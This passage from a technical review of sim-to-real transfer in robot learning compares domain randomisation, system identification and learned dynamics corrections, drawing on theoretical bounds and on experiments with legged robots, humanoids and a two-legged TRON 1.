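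No comparable bound covers Pan and colleagues' drone, whose whole policy changes every five seconds. The policy determines which data the drone collects, the data determine the residual, and the residual shapes the next policy. Pan and colleagues warn that errors in the learned residual can slow or spoil this process, which was noticeably less stable when the policy received only the image positions of a few landmarks instead of the drone's measured state. They propose having the drone sometimes fly in ways that reduce its uncertainty about the dynamics, which would bring back some of the exploration on the real system that the simulator had made unnecessary.

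## Does the real system lie within the randomised range?

Correcting an agent on the real system takes time and can break hardware. None of that would be necessary if training had already prepared the policy for the real system, and supporters of domain randomisation hope that wide ranges achieve this. Their argument has two premises:

1. The real system is one of the simulated systems, or very similar to one.
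2. The trained policy does well in every simulated system.

If a policy does well in every simulated system, and the real system is among them, the policy will also do well on the real system. Supporters of residual learning mostly doubt that the real system is among the simulated ones, since an effect missing from the simulator's equations is missing from every randomised version of it. But the policy may also do badly in some of the simulated systems, because training usually maximises only average performance across them.

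### The simulator as a set of decision processes

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, examine the argument mathematically by treating the randomised simulator as a set of M Markov decision processes. Each process consists of states, actions, a reward for each state and action, and the probability of each next state. Only these probabilities differ between processes, just as they differ between simulators with different masses or friction coefficients. An episode lasts H steps and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so no policy can receive a total reward above H.

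As in ordinary domain randomisation, training picks one process at random for each episode without revealing it to the policy. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward, which real training may not. They judge that policy by its sim-to-real gap on the real system f:

Gap(π) = R(π*, f) − R(π, f)

Here R(π, f) is the expected total reward of the policy π on the real system, and π* is the best possible policy for that system. This gap compares two policies on the real system, and it is zero when π does as well as a policy designed with perfect knowledge of the real dynamics. Aljalbout and colleagues' "performance gap" instead compares one policy in two environments.

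The theorems rest on two main assumptions, that the real system is exactly one of the M processes and that some policy can get from any state to any other within D steps on average, so no mistake is permanent. The second assumption fails if, for example, a robot has two buttons, one that starts a machine earning a reward of 1 per step and one that wrecks the robot. If the simulators differ in which button does which, the policy has to guess, and a wrong guess loses everything. Chen and colleagues prove that without the second assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. The assumption suits a fixed arm, which can usually return to an earlier position, but not a walking robot that can break a leg.

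### Why the policy needs memory

Suppose a command to go left moves the robot left in half of the simulators and right in the other half. A policy that reads only the robot's current position cannot adjust its commands to the simulator it is in. If it also has a record of its last command and the resulting movement, it can infer after one step which way the command moves the robot, and can avoid further mistakes for the rest of the episode.

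Chen and colleagues' proof generalises this idea by constructing a policy that first tries the actions whose results differ between processes, rules out the processes that don't fit, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. If every pair of processes differs clearly for at least one state and action, this works quickly, and the gap grows no faster than (log H)³. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tighten this bound to log H.

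If some processes are nearly alike, the policy may never tell them apart, but confusing them costs little per step. The bound is then

Gap ≤ c · D · √(M³ · H · log(MH))

where c is a constant. The gap grows roughly with √H, so the average loss per step shrinks as the episode gets longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can avoid growth of order √H on every possible set of processes.

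The theory fits Peng and colleagues' finding that memory made a policy trained with randomisation more successful on the real arm. But the bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. With ten simulators, D = 10 and c = 1, it exceeds H, the largest possible loss, until the episode reaches about 1.7 million steps. At 50 actions a second, that is more than nine hours without a reset.

### A good average can hide a bad case

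The factor M³ in the bound comes partly from averaging. Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M processes, compared with the best policy for that process. Its total loss is then at most M × C. The policy with the best average can't have a larger total, but its whole loss may fall in a single process. For example, losing 50 in one of ten simulators and nothing in the others gives the same average as losing 5 in each. So even when the real system is in the set, the guarantee for the policy with the best average is M times weaker than the best guarantee any policy could give across the whole set.

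Averaging can also hide safety violations. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) considers policies that must keep a quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. Such a policy can meet the limit on average across simulators yet far exceed it in the simulator that most resembles the real system.

One remedy is to train the policy to avoid situations in which the predictions of the randomised simulators diverge. At each training step, the algorithm gives the same state and action to several simulators, measures how much their predicted next states vary, and adds a multiple of this variance to the safety cost. On two real robots, policies trained this way without any real data stayed within their safety limits and performed at least as well as policies from ordinary domain randomisation.

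The penalty works only if disagreement between the simulators is a good guide to their error. Simulators that all leave out motor temperature make the same prediction for a hot motor as for a cold one, so they agree with one another and are all wrong.

### The price of a wide range

Most designers draw parameters from continuous ranges, which contain infinitely many simulators. Chen and colleagues' bound for this case divides by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. If "close" means within a window covering a tenth of each range, this probability is one in ten for one parameter and one in a thousand for three. For the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomised, it is 10⁻⁹⁵. Their policy worked anyway, probably because most of those parameters hardly affect how a puck slides. The formula still reflects a real trade-off, because a wider range is more likely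 to include the real system, but less of the training then uses simulators close to it.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study this trade-off in a much simpler problem. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. The cost grows with the square of the state and the square of the action, so a good controller keeps the state near zero without much effort. The designer doesn't know the numbers in the linear function and estimates them from N recorded experiments. Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways to use the estimate:

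- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact and computes the best controller for it. This corresponds to system identification followed by training in a single simulator.
- Robust control draws a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true values. For each system in the region, it considers how much more a controller costs than the best one for that system, and it chooses the controller for which the largest such excess is smallest.
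- Domain randomisation draws systems uniformly from the same region and minimises the average cost.

With enough data, the excess cost on the real system falls in proportion to 1/N for all three methods, so ten times as many experiments reduce it to about a tenth. The methods differ in the multiplier of 1/N. In the simplest case, each unknown number contributes an amount that depends on how uncertain it is and how much an error in it raises the cost. For certainty equivalence and domain randomisation, the multiplier is proportional to the sum of these contributions, which is the best any method can achieve. For robust control, the bound is proportional to the largest contribution times the number of unknowns. If four unknowns contribute 4, 1, 1 and 0, the sum is 6 and the bound for robust control is 16. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that robust control must do this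 badly, and their simulations are consistent with this.

With little data, robust control can do better than certainty equivalence. In one example, the system has a single state, which grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step without control. The designer estimates this factor as 1.01. The cost function penalises control heavily, so certainty equivalence subtracts only 4.24% of the state at each step. That would be enough if the estimate were right, but the real state still grows by about 0.8% per step, doubling roughly every 92 steps, so the cost grows without limit.

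A controller that can handle any multiplier from 0.3 to 1.8 avoids this failure. One example is the best controller for 1.8, the most unstable case. It keeps the real system under control, but its control cost is about 14 times that of the best controller for 1.05. More data shrinks the region and reduces this penalty, but robust control is still designed for the worst point in the region, while certainty equivalence is designed for the estimate itself. Robust control can therefore need fewer experiments to produce a working controller but perform worse as data accumulates.

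Domain randomisation seems to combine the advantages of robust control and certainty equivalence. In 500 simulated repetitions with a three-variable system, it stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. With more experiments, it improved faster than robust control and caught up with certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues could prove only this second result. They could not rule out that, when the randomised region is wide, the controller with the best average performance does very badly near the true values.

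Training also does not always find the controller with the best average performance. In a second paper, *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient-based training finds it for this linear problem if the simulated systems are similar enough. Their formula allows the matrices describing any two systems to differ by at most two millionths. Their experiments suggest that this condition is far stricter than necessary, since training failed only when no single controller could stabilise all the systems. They also tested controllers on a real pendulum attached to a rotating arm, using rough estimates of its physical parameters. The randomised controller balanced the pendulum more often than one that treated the estimates as exact.

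These proofs all assume that the real system is linear, so that some choice of parameter values reproduces it. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that robotics researchers value domain randomisation largely because it is robust to other kinds of model error, and they leave that case to future work.

### When the real system is outside the set

If the real system is not one of the M processes, Chen and colleagues' theorems don't apply, and the policy may do well or badly, with no proven limit on its loss. The bound for continuous ranges divides by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real system. If the real system lies outside the range, that probability may be zero, which leaves no bound.

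The proof fails at the step where the policy rules out simulators. Suppose the policy trained on frictionless blocks, with no random forces, gives the real block a 1 N push and the block stays still. No simulator in the set could have produced that result. The policy still outputs an action, but its training did nothing to make that action a good one, and memory can't help it recognise a situation that never occurred in training.

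Some methods, such as DROPO, fit the randomisation ranges to recordings of the real system. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with enough informative data, the fitted distribution shrinks to the true parameters if the real system is in the simulated family. If it is not, the fit still converges, but only to the distribution that best explains the recordings. A designer therefore can't tell from convergence alone whether the real system is in the family.

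A better check is whether the fitted simulators could plausibly have produced each recorded step. Fickinger and colleagues' main proofs require every recorded step to have some minimum probability under the simulators. No frictionless simulator could produce a step in which a block stays still under a 1 N push, so this check would reveal the missing friction, but only if such a push had been recorded.

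### How much a small error can cost

A real system may also lie just outside the range. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, bounds how much a policy's total reward can differ between a slightly wrong model and the real system. It uses discounted rewards, so a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its value. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

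Let ε be the total variation error, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system assign to any set of next states. If the model's rewards are correct, the lemma states that

|R(π, f) − R(π, f_sim)| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. Even though the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point, the guarantee allows an error of 99 out of a possible 100, which makes it almost useless. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this to the error growing with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

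Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that part of this pessimism is unnecessary. The original lemma adds another 1% of error at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead calculate how much of the probability the model and the real system must still share after t steps, which is at least 0.99ᵗ and so never falls below zero. Their bound is

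1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

which gives about 49.7 in the same case. But this bound limits the error in predicting one policy's reward. A policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice as much, 99.5 out of 100.

No better general bound is possible, because some systems are this sensitive. Suppose a simulated robot stays upright for ever and earns 1 per step, for a total of 100. The real robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step and never gets up, so its expected total is about 50. If it could get up one step after each fall, its total would be about 99. The model's error while the robot is upright is the same in both cases, but it lowers the total by about fifty times as much when the fall is permanent. So a designer needs to know both how large the model's error is and whether the robot can recover from its effects.

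Total variation is also a poor measure for most robot simulators, which predict a single next state. If the simulator predicts a speed of 0.100 m/s and the real block moves at 0.101 m/s, the two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation error is 1. The bound that As and colleagues use for safety costs instead uses the distance between the predicted and true states, here 0.001 m/s. It multiplies this distance by a number that reflects how sharply future cost changes with the state. Nobody knows that number in advance, and it is large wherever a tiny difference in state decides whether the robot falls.

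### A table 6 mm too high

A few millimetres can matter a great deal to a real gripper, as an experiment by Hughes (2026) shows. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* describes a policy for picking up objects, trained with domain randomisation in a simulator that treats all bodies as rigid. The policy then controlled a real arm with either a rigid gripper or a compliant one, which gives way when it presses against something.

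| Table raised by 6 mm | Rigid gripper | Compliant gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that achieved a lift | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Trials with a safety stop | 53.3% | 16.7% |

The implications for domain randomisation depend on the table heights used in training. If they stopped short of 6 mm, the policy failed because the real system was outside its range. If they included 6 mm, the policy failed within its range, and widening the range would not have fixed the problem. The second case is a serious possibility, since Jin and colleagues varied their simulated table by up to 3 cm.

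The simulator did not model the compliant gripper's softness, so fitting this gripper moved the real system further from the simulated ones, yet performance improved. An unmodelled effect can therefore help a policy as well as harm it. Here the softness probably absorbed small position errors that would otherwise have caused collisions. The percentages are consistent with 30 trials per gripper, with 19 lifts for the compliant gripper and 11 for the other. If those were the counts, the size of the benefit is still quite uncertain.

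### Why variety can still help outside the range

Supporters of domain randomisation can reply that the real system can lie outside the randomised range, as long as some simulator in the range requires the same actions as the real system in the states the policy visits. This is a much weaker condition than including the real system in the range. The frictionless block with a constant opposing force met this condition, because once the block slides, that force requires the same push as friction does.

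Several results on real robots support this reply. Peng and colleagues' arm pushed a puck about as well with a packet of crisps underneath it as without, and Kumar and colleagues' robot walked on sand and mud after training on rigid simulated ground. *Body Randomization Reduces the Sim-to-Real Gap for Compliant Quadruped Locomotion* reports a similar benefit for a four-legged robot with passively flexible parts, which are hard to simulate accurately. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) cites Valassakis and colleagues' finding that applying random forces in training competed well with online adaptation when the model was wrong.

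It is hard to tell from such successes how far outside the range a policy can work, because some simulator in the range may have behaved much like sand. A clearer test would keep the real system fixed, leave one known effect out of the simulator, and widen the other ranges step by step. Any improvement on the real system would then be due to the extra variety.

For parametric errors, *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) proves that, if rewards and dynamics change smoothly with the parameters, the error in a policy's predicted reward grows at most in proportion to the distance between the training parameters and the real ones. For a policy trained on blocks of up to 2 kg, the bound on the extra error is ten times as large at 3 kg as at 2.1 kg, which rules out a sudden collapse in between. The smoothness assumption can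 fail when contact changes the dynamics abruptly, as when a foot that used to clear a step by a millimetre now catches on it. The result also does not cover structural errors, because a distance between parameter values cannot represent an effect that has no parameter.

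## What happens when the methods are compared directly

Training a policy on a range of simulators wide enough to include something like the real system can make it worse at controlling that system, because it also has to cope with all the others. Supporters of system identification and learned corrections expect better performance from a policy trained on one accurate model. Several experiments are relevant to this dispute, but few compare the methods on equal terms.

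### Why one policy for many simulators is cautious

A two-legged robot's feet slip if its body accelerates horizontally at more than about μg, where μ is the floor's coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ = 1.2 the limit is about 11.8 m/s², and with μ = 0.05 it is about 0.5 m/s². If a policy can't tell which floor it is on until the robot slips, it must stay below about 0.5 m/s² everywhere, or the robot will sometimes fall.

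Training for average reward often favours a cautious gait, because a fall ends the episode and forfeits all later reward. Suppose a robot with a brisk gait earns 110 on four floors out of five but falls immediately on the fifth and earns nothing, while a slow gait earns 90 on every floor. The brisk gait averages 88 and the slow one 90, so training selects the slow gait even though the brisk one is better on most floors. If the real floor has good grip, the slow gait earns 20 points less than the brisk one would, and longer training on the same floors won't close that gap.

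A history-conditioned policy can recover some of this loss by inferring the friction as the robot walks. But a robot whose feet don't slip moves much the same on a fairly slippery floor as on a rough one. To learn how much grip it has, it must come close to slipping, which is the risk the slow gait avoids.

If the ranges are chosen carelessly, drawing each parameter independently can also produce combinations that no real robot has, such as a heavy body with almost no rotational inertia. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on such combinations may learn to ignore differences that matter.

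A common way of measuring transfer doesn't show how much performance a policy loses by being cautious. Aljalbout and colleagues define the goal of transfer as making the performance gap between simulation and reality as small as possible. By that measure, a policy that stands still in both gets a perfect score. The loss from caution can be seen only in performance on the robot itself.

### Two early studies of four-legged robots

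In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) worked with the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Their standard simulator had two serious faults. Its motors stayed stable under settings that made real motors oscillate, and its sensor readings arrived instantly, while the real robot's typically reached the policy 15 to 19 milliseconds late. The team wrote a better motor model, in which torque levels off as the current rises, and added the measured delay.

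They then compared three groups of trotting policies, trained in the standard simulator, in the same simulator with random pushes, and in the improved simulator with random pushes. From each group, they ran the three policies that scored highest in simulation three times each on the robot. All of these policies did well in simulation, but only the third group did well on the robot. The improved simulator needed both the motor model and the delay, since policies trained with only one of them did not work.

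He and Xu cite this study as evidence that randomising the dynamics is not enough on its own, but the comparison supports a narrower claim. The second group trained with pushes that lasted 0.06 seconds and came every 1.2 seconds, not with varied delays or motor strengths. Brief pushes are a poor imitation of a lasting motor error, and no push imitates a late sensor reading. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the standard simulator would have done with widely varied delays.

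Once the simulator was good, randomisation did narrow the gap between simulation and robot. Tan and colleagues varied mass, delay, battery voltage and other parameters within ranges based on their measurements. In simulated tests across those ranges, the randomised policies had a lower average reward than the non-randomised ones, but their results varied less. The policies that performed best on the robot were trained with randomisation and used only four inputs, the body's tilt in two directions and how fast each tilt was changing. They trotted more than three metres in all nine runs. Adding the eight motor angles as inputs improved performance in simulation but made it worse on the robot.

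*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) used a similar combination on a newer robot, the four-legged Unitree Go1. The project randomised friction, mass and starting conditions, but transfer to the real robot remained difficult until a learned motor model was added.

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) questioned whether a four-legged robot needs randomised dynamics. An earlier team had found that policies for the same robot model, the Laikago, failed on hardware unless they were adapted there. Xie's team trained policies without varying the simulator, and these worked on the real robot immediately. A trotting policy carried an extra 10 kg without falling and tolerated a 16-millisecond delay, about four times the robot's own.

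The explanation lay in the controller, which makes each joint behave like a spring that pulls towards the angle the policy sets. The earlier team had used a stiffness of 220, while Xie and colleagues used 40 and also gave the policy an estimate of the body's velocity. When they raised the stiffness to 160 or removed the velocity estimate, the policies failed on the robot, even with randomised dynamics.

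A soft joint gives way if a foot lands earlier than expected, so an error in the simulated contact does less harm. Instead of randomising or correcting the simulator, the designer can therefore make the robot less sensitive to the simulator's errors.

Randomisation also reduced the trotting policies' top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. It didn't reliably make policies more robust. In one simulated test of policies without the velocity estimate, those trained without randomisation could carry about 18 kg extra, while the randomised ones could carry only about 9 kg, even though their training had varied the mass.

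Delay was the exception, because policies trained without randomisation failed when it exceeded about 17 milliseconds. A policy trained with only the delay randomised, up to 20 milliseconds, coped with 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues therefore advise finding out which parameters a policy is sensitive to and randomising only those.

A difference in delay helps reconcile the results on the two robots. The Minitaur's delay was close to the point at which the unrandomised Laikago policies failed, while the Laikago's was under 4 milliseconds. The delay at which policies fail may differ between robots, but Xie and colleagues mention the Minitaur as a robot that needed randomised delays. They tested only one policy per gait on hardware and expected a larger reality gap for running and jumping.

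### Fewer random parameters for humanoids

*FADA* (2026) describes randomisation as standard in humanoid control but notes that broad ranges often produce overly conservative policies. Some recent projects randomise less and put more effort into the simulation model.

In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to perform cartwheels, sprints and jumping spins. Apart from random pushes, they randomised only ground friction, small errors in joint calibration and the position of the torso's centre of mass. As on the Laikago, the joints are fairly soft. The team calculated each joint's stiffness from the inertia of its motor and used the same settings for every movement.

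*Towards bridging the gap* randomises none of the robot's own dynamics, though it varies the terrain and ground friction and applies random pushes. Its fitted simulators produced working policies for three main robots and ten others. One of these robots, ANYmal, used 32% less energy per unit of distance than with earlier methods. This saving can't be attributed only to leaving out randomisation, because the team also introduced a new reward that penalises energy losses in the motors.

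The accuracy of a fit depends on its recordings, so in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) also choose which motions to record. They first fit the trunk's mass, centre of mass and inertia, and the level at which each motor's torque tapers off, to recordings of ordinary movements. An optimiser then searches for walking commands that maximise the Fisher information about these parameters, which is high when a small change in a parameter would noticeably change the motion. The team records the robot following these commands and repeats the fit. For the sliding block, this search would favour pushes of different sizes over repeated 4 N pushes.

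Policies trained on the refined model did 42 to 63% better than the baselines. The tasks included precise jumps and weaving between poles, and the four-legged robot carried a load of about a third of its weight. An accurate model is particularly useful for these tasks because the robots had no feedback about their position in the room, so they could not correct a jump that was slightly too short.

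Other humanoid projects have instead added randomisation. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) mostly copied the set-up of Liao and colleagues but found that more randomisation, including of body mass and joint stiffness, made a real Unitree G1 steadier. When the policy in *HuMBLE* (2026) first ran on a G1, the ankles were too stiff, and the team fixed this by training on randomly rough ground. They introduced it only halfway through training so that the policy could first learn the style of human movement on a flat surface.

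*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares randomisation ranges that differ only in width. It reports an average error in forward speed of 0.20 m/s with tuned ranges, 0.27 with wider ones and 0.35 with narrower ones. Results for sideways and turning movements hardly changed. The tuned ranges had an advantage because the team had adjusted them for this robot. But narrowing the ranges increased the forward-speed error more than widening them did, which doesn't fit a simple rule that less randomisation means better performance.

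### Five methods on one two-legged robot

The most direct comparison of the main approaches dates from November 2026. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Rui Dai's team used a TRON 1, a 19 kg two-legged robot whose feet are points, which makes it easy to unbalance. They tested it under two difficult conditions, a 15 kg load on its body and a slippery floor. The five methods were:

- narrow randomisation, with added loads of −1 to 3 kg and friction coefficients of 0.4 to 1.2, so that both test conditions lay outside the ranges
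- wide randomisation, with loads of −1 to 20 kg and friction of 0.05 to 1.5, which included both conditions
- RMA, which infers the current conditions from recent motion, trained on the wide ranges
- system identification, which fitted the added mass and the friction to recordings from the test condition and trained a policy with those values
- a learned dynamics model, tuned on the same recordings, in which the narrowly trained policy then practised further.

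The recordings amounted to about 30 minutes for each condition.

#### A network in place of the simulator

A learned dynamics model replaces the simulator's equations with a neural network, in this case a transformer, the type used in language models. It predicts the next sensor readings from the last 16 steps of readings and actions. It learns first from simulations with varied parameters and then from the recordings. The reward also depends on quantities that the robot can't measure, such as the speed of its body, so a second network, trained only on simulated data, estimates those. The policy then trains entirely on the outputs of the two networks.

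A dynamics model learned entirely from data has no equations of motion, so in principle it can learn effects that no setting of a simulator's parameters would reproduce. But its predictions may violate physics where data is lacking. One such model, trained on recordings from a single policy, predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in the simulator.

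The team's main remedy was to collect data with many different policies. In a simulated test with the total data held constant, increasing the number of policies from 1 to 320 raised the final policy's score from 0.15 to 0.90. They used 20 policies for each test condition. The model also makes several predictions at once, and the policy loses reward wherever these disagree. In a separate simulated test, removing that penalty lowered success on the slippery floor from 94% to 78%.

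Practice runs inside the model lasted only two seconds, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next, so errors build up. With runs of 20 seconds, success on the slippery floor fell to 13%.

#### Results in simulation

The only comparison that included all five methods was sim-to-sim, with training in one simulator, Isaac Sim, and testing in another, MuJoCo. Each test lasted 1,000 seconds, with a new speed command every ten seconds. The success rate is the share of commands completed without a failure. The table gives averages over three training runs.

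| Method | Success with 15 kg load | Speed error (m/s) | Success on slippery floor | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 1.29 | 54% | 0.52 |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | not given | 0% | not given |
| RMA | 70% | 0.44 | 95% | 0.28 |
| System identification | 96% | 0.32 | 0% | 1.07 |
| Learned dynamics model | 97% | 0.24 | 99% | 0.27 |

The robot trained with wide randomisation got its two zeros for walking in a deep crouch, on its knees, not for falling. This posture kept it stable across the wide range of training conditions, but the task required upright walking, so the team counted it as failure and did not report a speed error.

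The crouch is an example of caution, but the reward penalised it only lightly. Under the published formula, the robot lost 0.09 points per step if its body was 0.3 m too low, plus 0.25 for each part other than the feet that touched the ground, while it could earn up to 1.5 for following the commanded speed. Heavier penalties might have kept it upright. The RMA policy, trained on the same wide ranges, walked upright, so wide ranges don't make crouching inevitable.

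With the load, system identification had a success rate of 96% and the learned model 97%, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs. But the learned model's policy followed the speed commands more closely, and its joints used about a quarter less power.

On the slippery floor, system identification estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89, but the true value was 0.25. The resulting policy was trained with over three times the available grip and failed every time. Narrow randomisation used no recordings and still completed 54% of the commands, so in this test relying on a wrong estimate was worse than having none.

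This failure is surprising because friction is one of the simulator's parameters, so the fit could have chosen 0.25. One possible cause is that a recording gives information about friction only when something slips. Another is that the two simulators compute contact differently. The fit could adjust only two numbers, so it may have changed the friction to compensate for differences like this. A fit can therefore miss a parameter's correct value even when the simulator includes that parameter.

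RMA's result on the slippery floor is the best evidence for randomisation in this comparison. With no data from the test condition, RMA came within four percentage points of a method that had 30 minutes of such data, and its speed error was nearly the same. With the load, it did much worse, and its results varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 26 points.

The deliberate changes in the test conditions were parametric, since the simulator has parameters for both load and friction, although the paper calls them unmodelled variations. Any structural errors came only from differences between Isaac Sim and MuJoCo. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how the methods handle an effect that the simulator can't represent, which is where learned models should have their greatest advantage.

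#### Results on the real robot

On hardware, the team tested only narrow randomisation and the learned model, with five trials per condition. The slippery floor was a plastic sheet coated with oil. The narrowly randomised policy failed every trial. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil.

These results make it very likely that adaptation helped. The adapted policy's reliability is much less certain, since four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The results also don't show whether RMA or system identification would have done as well on the real robot. A large improvement was also easier to achieve because the baseline's training ranges excluded both conditions.

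### Weak baselines, few trials and simulated stand-ins

Researchers usually take more care with a new method than with the methods they compare it to. System identification has been an especially weak baseline. ASAP's comparison tried only three values per parameter, and *Beyond Domain Randomization* used system identification to fit only two numbers, whereas *Towards bridging the gap* fitted 49. The losses to learned models under those conditions are therefore weak evidence against thorough system identification.

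Trying to make a comparison fair can also weaken the baseline. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* compares its method with a stand-in for ASAP, rebuilt in the paper's own simulator with an equally small network. This equalises the conditions, but the stand-in corrects a single motor swinging a metal bar on a table, which is very different from correcting a humanoid's ankles.

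Engineers often combine the methods, which comparisons between pure versions also leave out. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends identifying the important dynamics first and then randomising whatever remains uncertain, much as Tan and colleagues did with the Minitaur. A useful baseline for a learned correction would be a carefully fitted simulator with modest randomisation and a history-conditioned policy, but none of the comparisons above includes one.

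The number of trials limits what most hardware tests can show. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 90% takes about 60 trials per method, but several of the studies have five or ten. Repeating trials with one policy also doesn't measure the variation between training runs. RMA's spread of 26 points in simulation suggests that a hardware test of one trained policy could greatly overstate or understate a method's performance, however many trials it includes.

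Sim-to-sim tests are easy to repeat, but their results may not hold on a real robot. In simulation, the Laikago's pacing policies could carry about 20 kg extra and climb a slope of 13 degrees. The one that Xie and colleagues tested on the robot managed 8 kg and 4 degrees. For the TRON 1, narrow randomisation completed 54% of commands on the simulated slippery floor but none of the five real trials on oil. The two scores measure different things, and the oil may have been more slippery than the simulated floor, but the simulated figure would have been a poor guide to the real outcome. Simulated tests can still be useful if they rank the methods correctly, but only two of the five methods were tested on the real TRON 1, so the ranking of all five can't be checked.

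### How much real data each method used

The methods also use very different amounts of real data. The table lists the data used to fit, correct or adapt each one, excluding measurements used to build the original simulator.

| Method | Robot | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation in its pure form, and RMA | Various | None |
| System identification in *Towards bridging the gap* | Legged robots | 20 to 60 seconds per recording |
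| Swift's residual models | Racing drone | About 50 seconds |
| Learned motor network of Hwangbo and colleagues | ANYmal | Under 4 minutes |
| Dao and Fern's correction | Four-legged robot | Under 5 minutes |
| Residual action model of Fey and colleagues | Humanoid | 6.5 minutes |
| ASAP's ankle correction | Unitree G1 | 100 recorded clips |
| SPARR's residual policy | Fixed arm | 20 successful attempts and 30 minutes of practice per task |
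| Learned dynamics model in *Beyond Domain Randomization* | TRON 1 | About 30 minutes per condition |

Collecting a minute of data took more equipment or carried more risk in some rows than in others. ANYmal needed torque sensors, and Swift and ASAP needed external cameras. The robots in *Towards bridging the gap* hung in the air, where they could not fall, while the TRON 1 had to walk with a heavy load or on a slippery floor before it had a policy suited to either. The TRON 1 team lists safer data collection as future work.

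The methods also differ in how long their data stays useful. A motor model stays useful as long as the motors behave the same, whatever the robot carries. The TRON 1's learned dynamics model was tuned to one load or one floor, so its policy may need another half hour of recordings when that condition changes. RMA needs no new recordings, which could outweigh a lower success rate for a robot whose load changes every few minutes.

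In the five-way comparison, system identification and the learned model used the same recordings, so the comparison between those two was fair. The randomised policies and RMA used no recordings, so comparing them with the learned model can't separate the benefit of a learned model from the benefit of having any real data. The team could have addressed this by using the recordings to choose the randomisation ranges, as DROPO does, and comparing the resulting policy with the learned model.

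### Grading 185 transfer claims

He and Xu examined this kind of problem across robot learning. They took one central claim from each of 185 papers and graded the evidence for it on a five-level scale, from E0 to E4. E0 is for a demonstration with no comparison. To reach E3, a paper must compare conditions that differ only in what they transfer, such as a policy or a simulator, and that use the same real-data budget and test. To reach E4, it must also report the number of trials or training runs and a measure of spread.

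Of the 185 claims, 145 (78.4%) reached at least E3, but only 15 (8.1%) reached E4. The 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality scored about the same: 34 (79.1%) reached at least E3, and three (7.0%) reached E4. Some teams may have repeated their experiments without publishing the spread, and they would get the same grade as teams that never repeated theirs.

The first percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because a claim of zero-shot transfer can reach E3 by comparing a method with a copy of itself that lacks one component. Such a test shows that the component matters, but not that the method beats a strong competitor. A paper can also reach E4 entirely in simulation, since the scale does not measure realism. The comparison between system identification and the learned model on the simulated TRON 1 would probably qualify for E4, while the comparison between the learned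 model and RMA would fall short of E3 because their data were unequal.

He and Xu also looked for independent replications, in which a team sharing no authors with the original paper repeats the specific comparison under closely similar conditions. They found none for the 185 claims. One person did the main grading, the papers were a curated selection rather than a random sample, and the graded set ended in July 2026, so replications may exist elsewhere.

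A replication could settle the disagreement over humanoids. Liao and colleagues got a humanoid to do cartwheels with three randomised quantities, and *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* found that a similar set-up worked better when more quantities were randomised. The second project also used a different learning algorithm and different movements. It will remain unclear which of these differences mattered until someone repeats the test on the same robot and changes only the randomisation.

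## Does a learned correction hold in conditions it has not seen?

A correction can match its recordings perfectly and still be wrong in other conditions. From a recording of a single 4 N push, we can't distinguish friction on the block from extra mass. For the same reason, we can't determine whether a correction should subtract 2 N from every push or halve each one.

Sceptics expect a flexible neural network to learn many rules like the halving rule. Supporters of residual learning reply that a well-designed correction describes part of the machine, such as its motors, and that a motor responds to a command in the same way whatever the task. ASAP's correction improved the robot's performance of a celebration movement that was not in the training data, but one movement is a weak test of whether the correction holds in new conditions.

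### From walking to running and jumping

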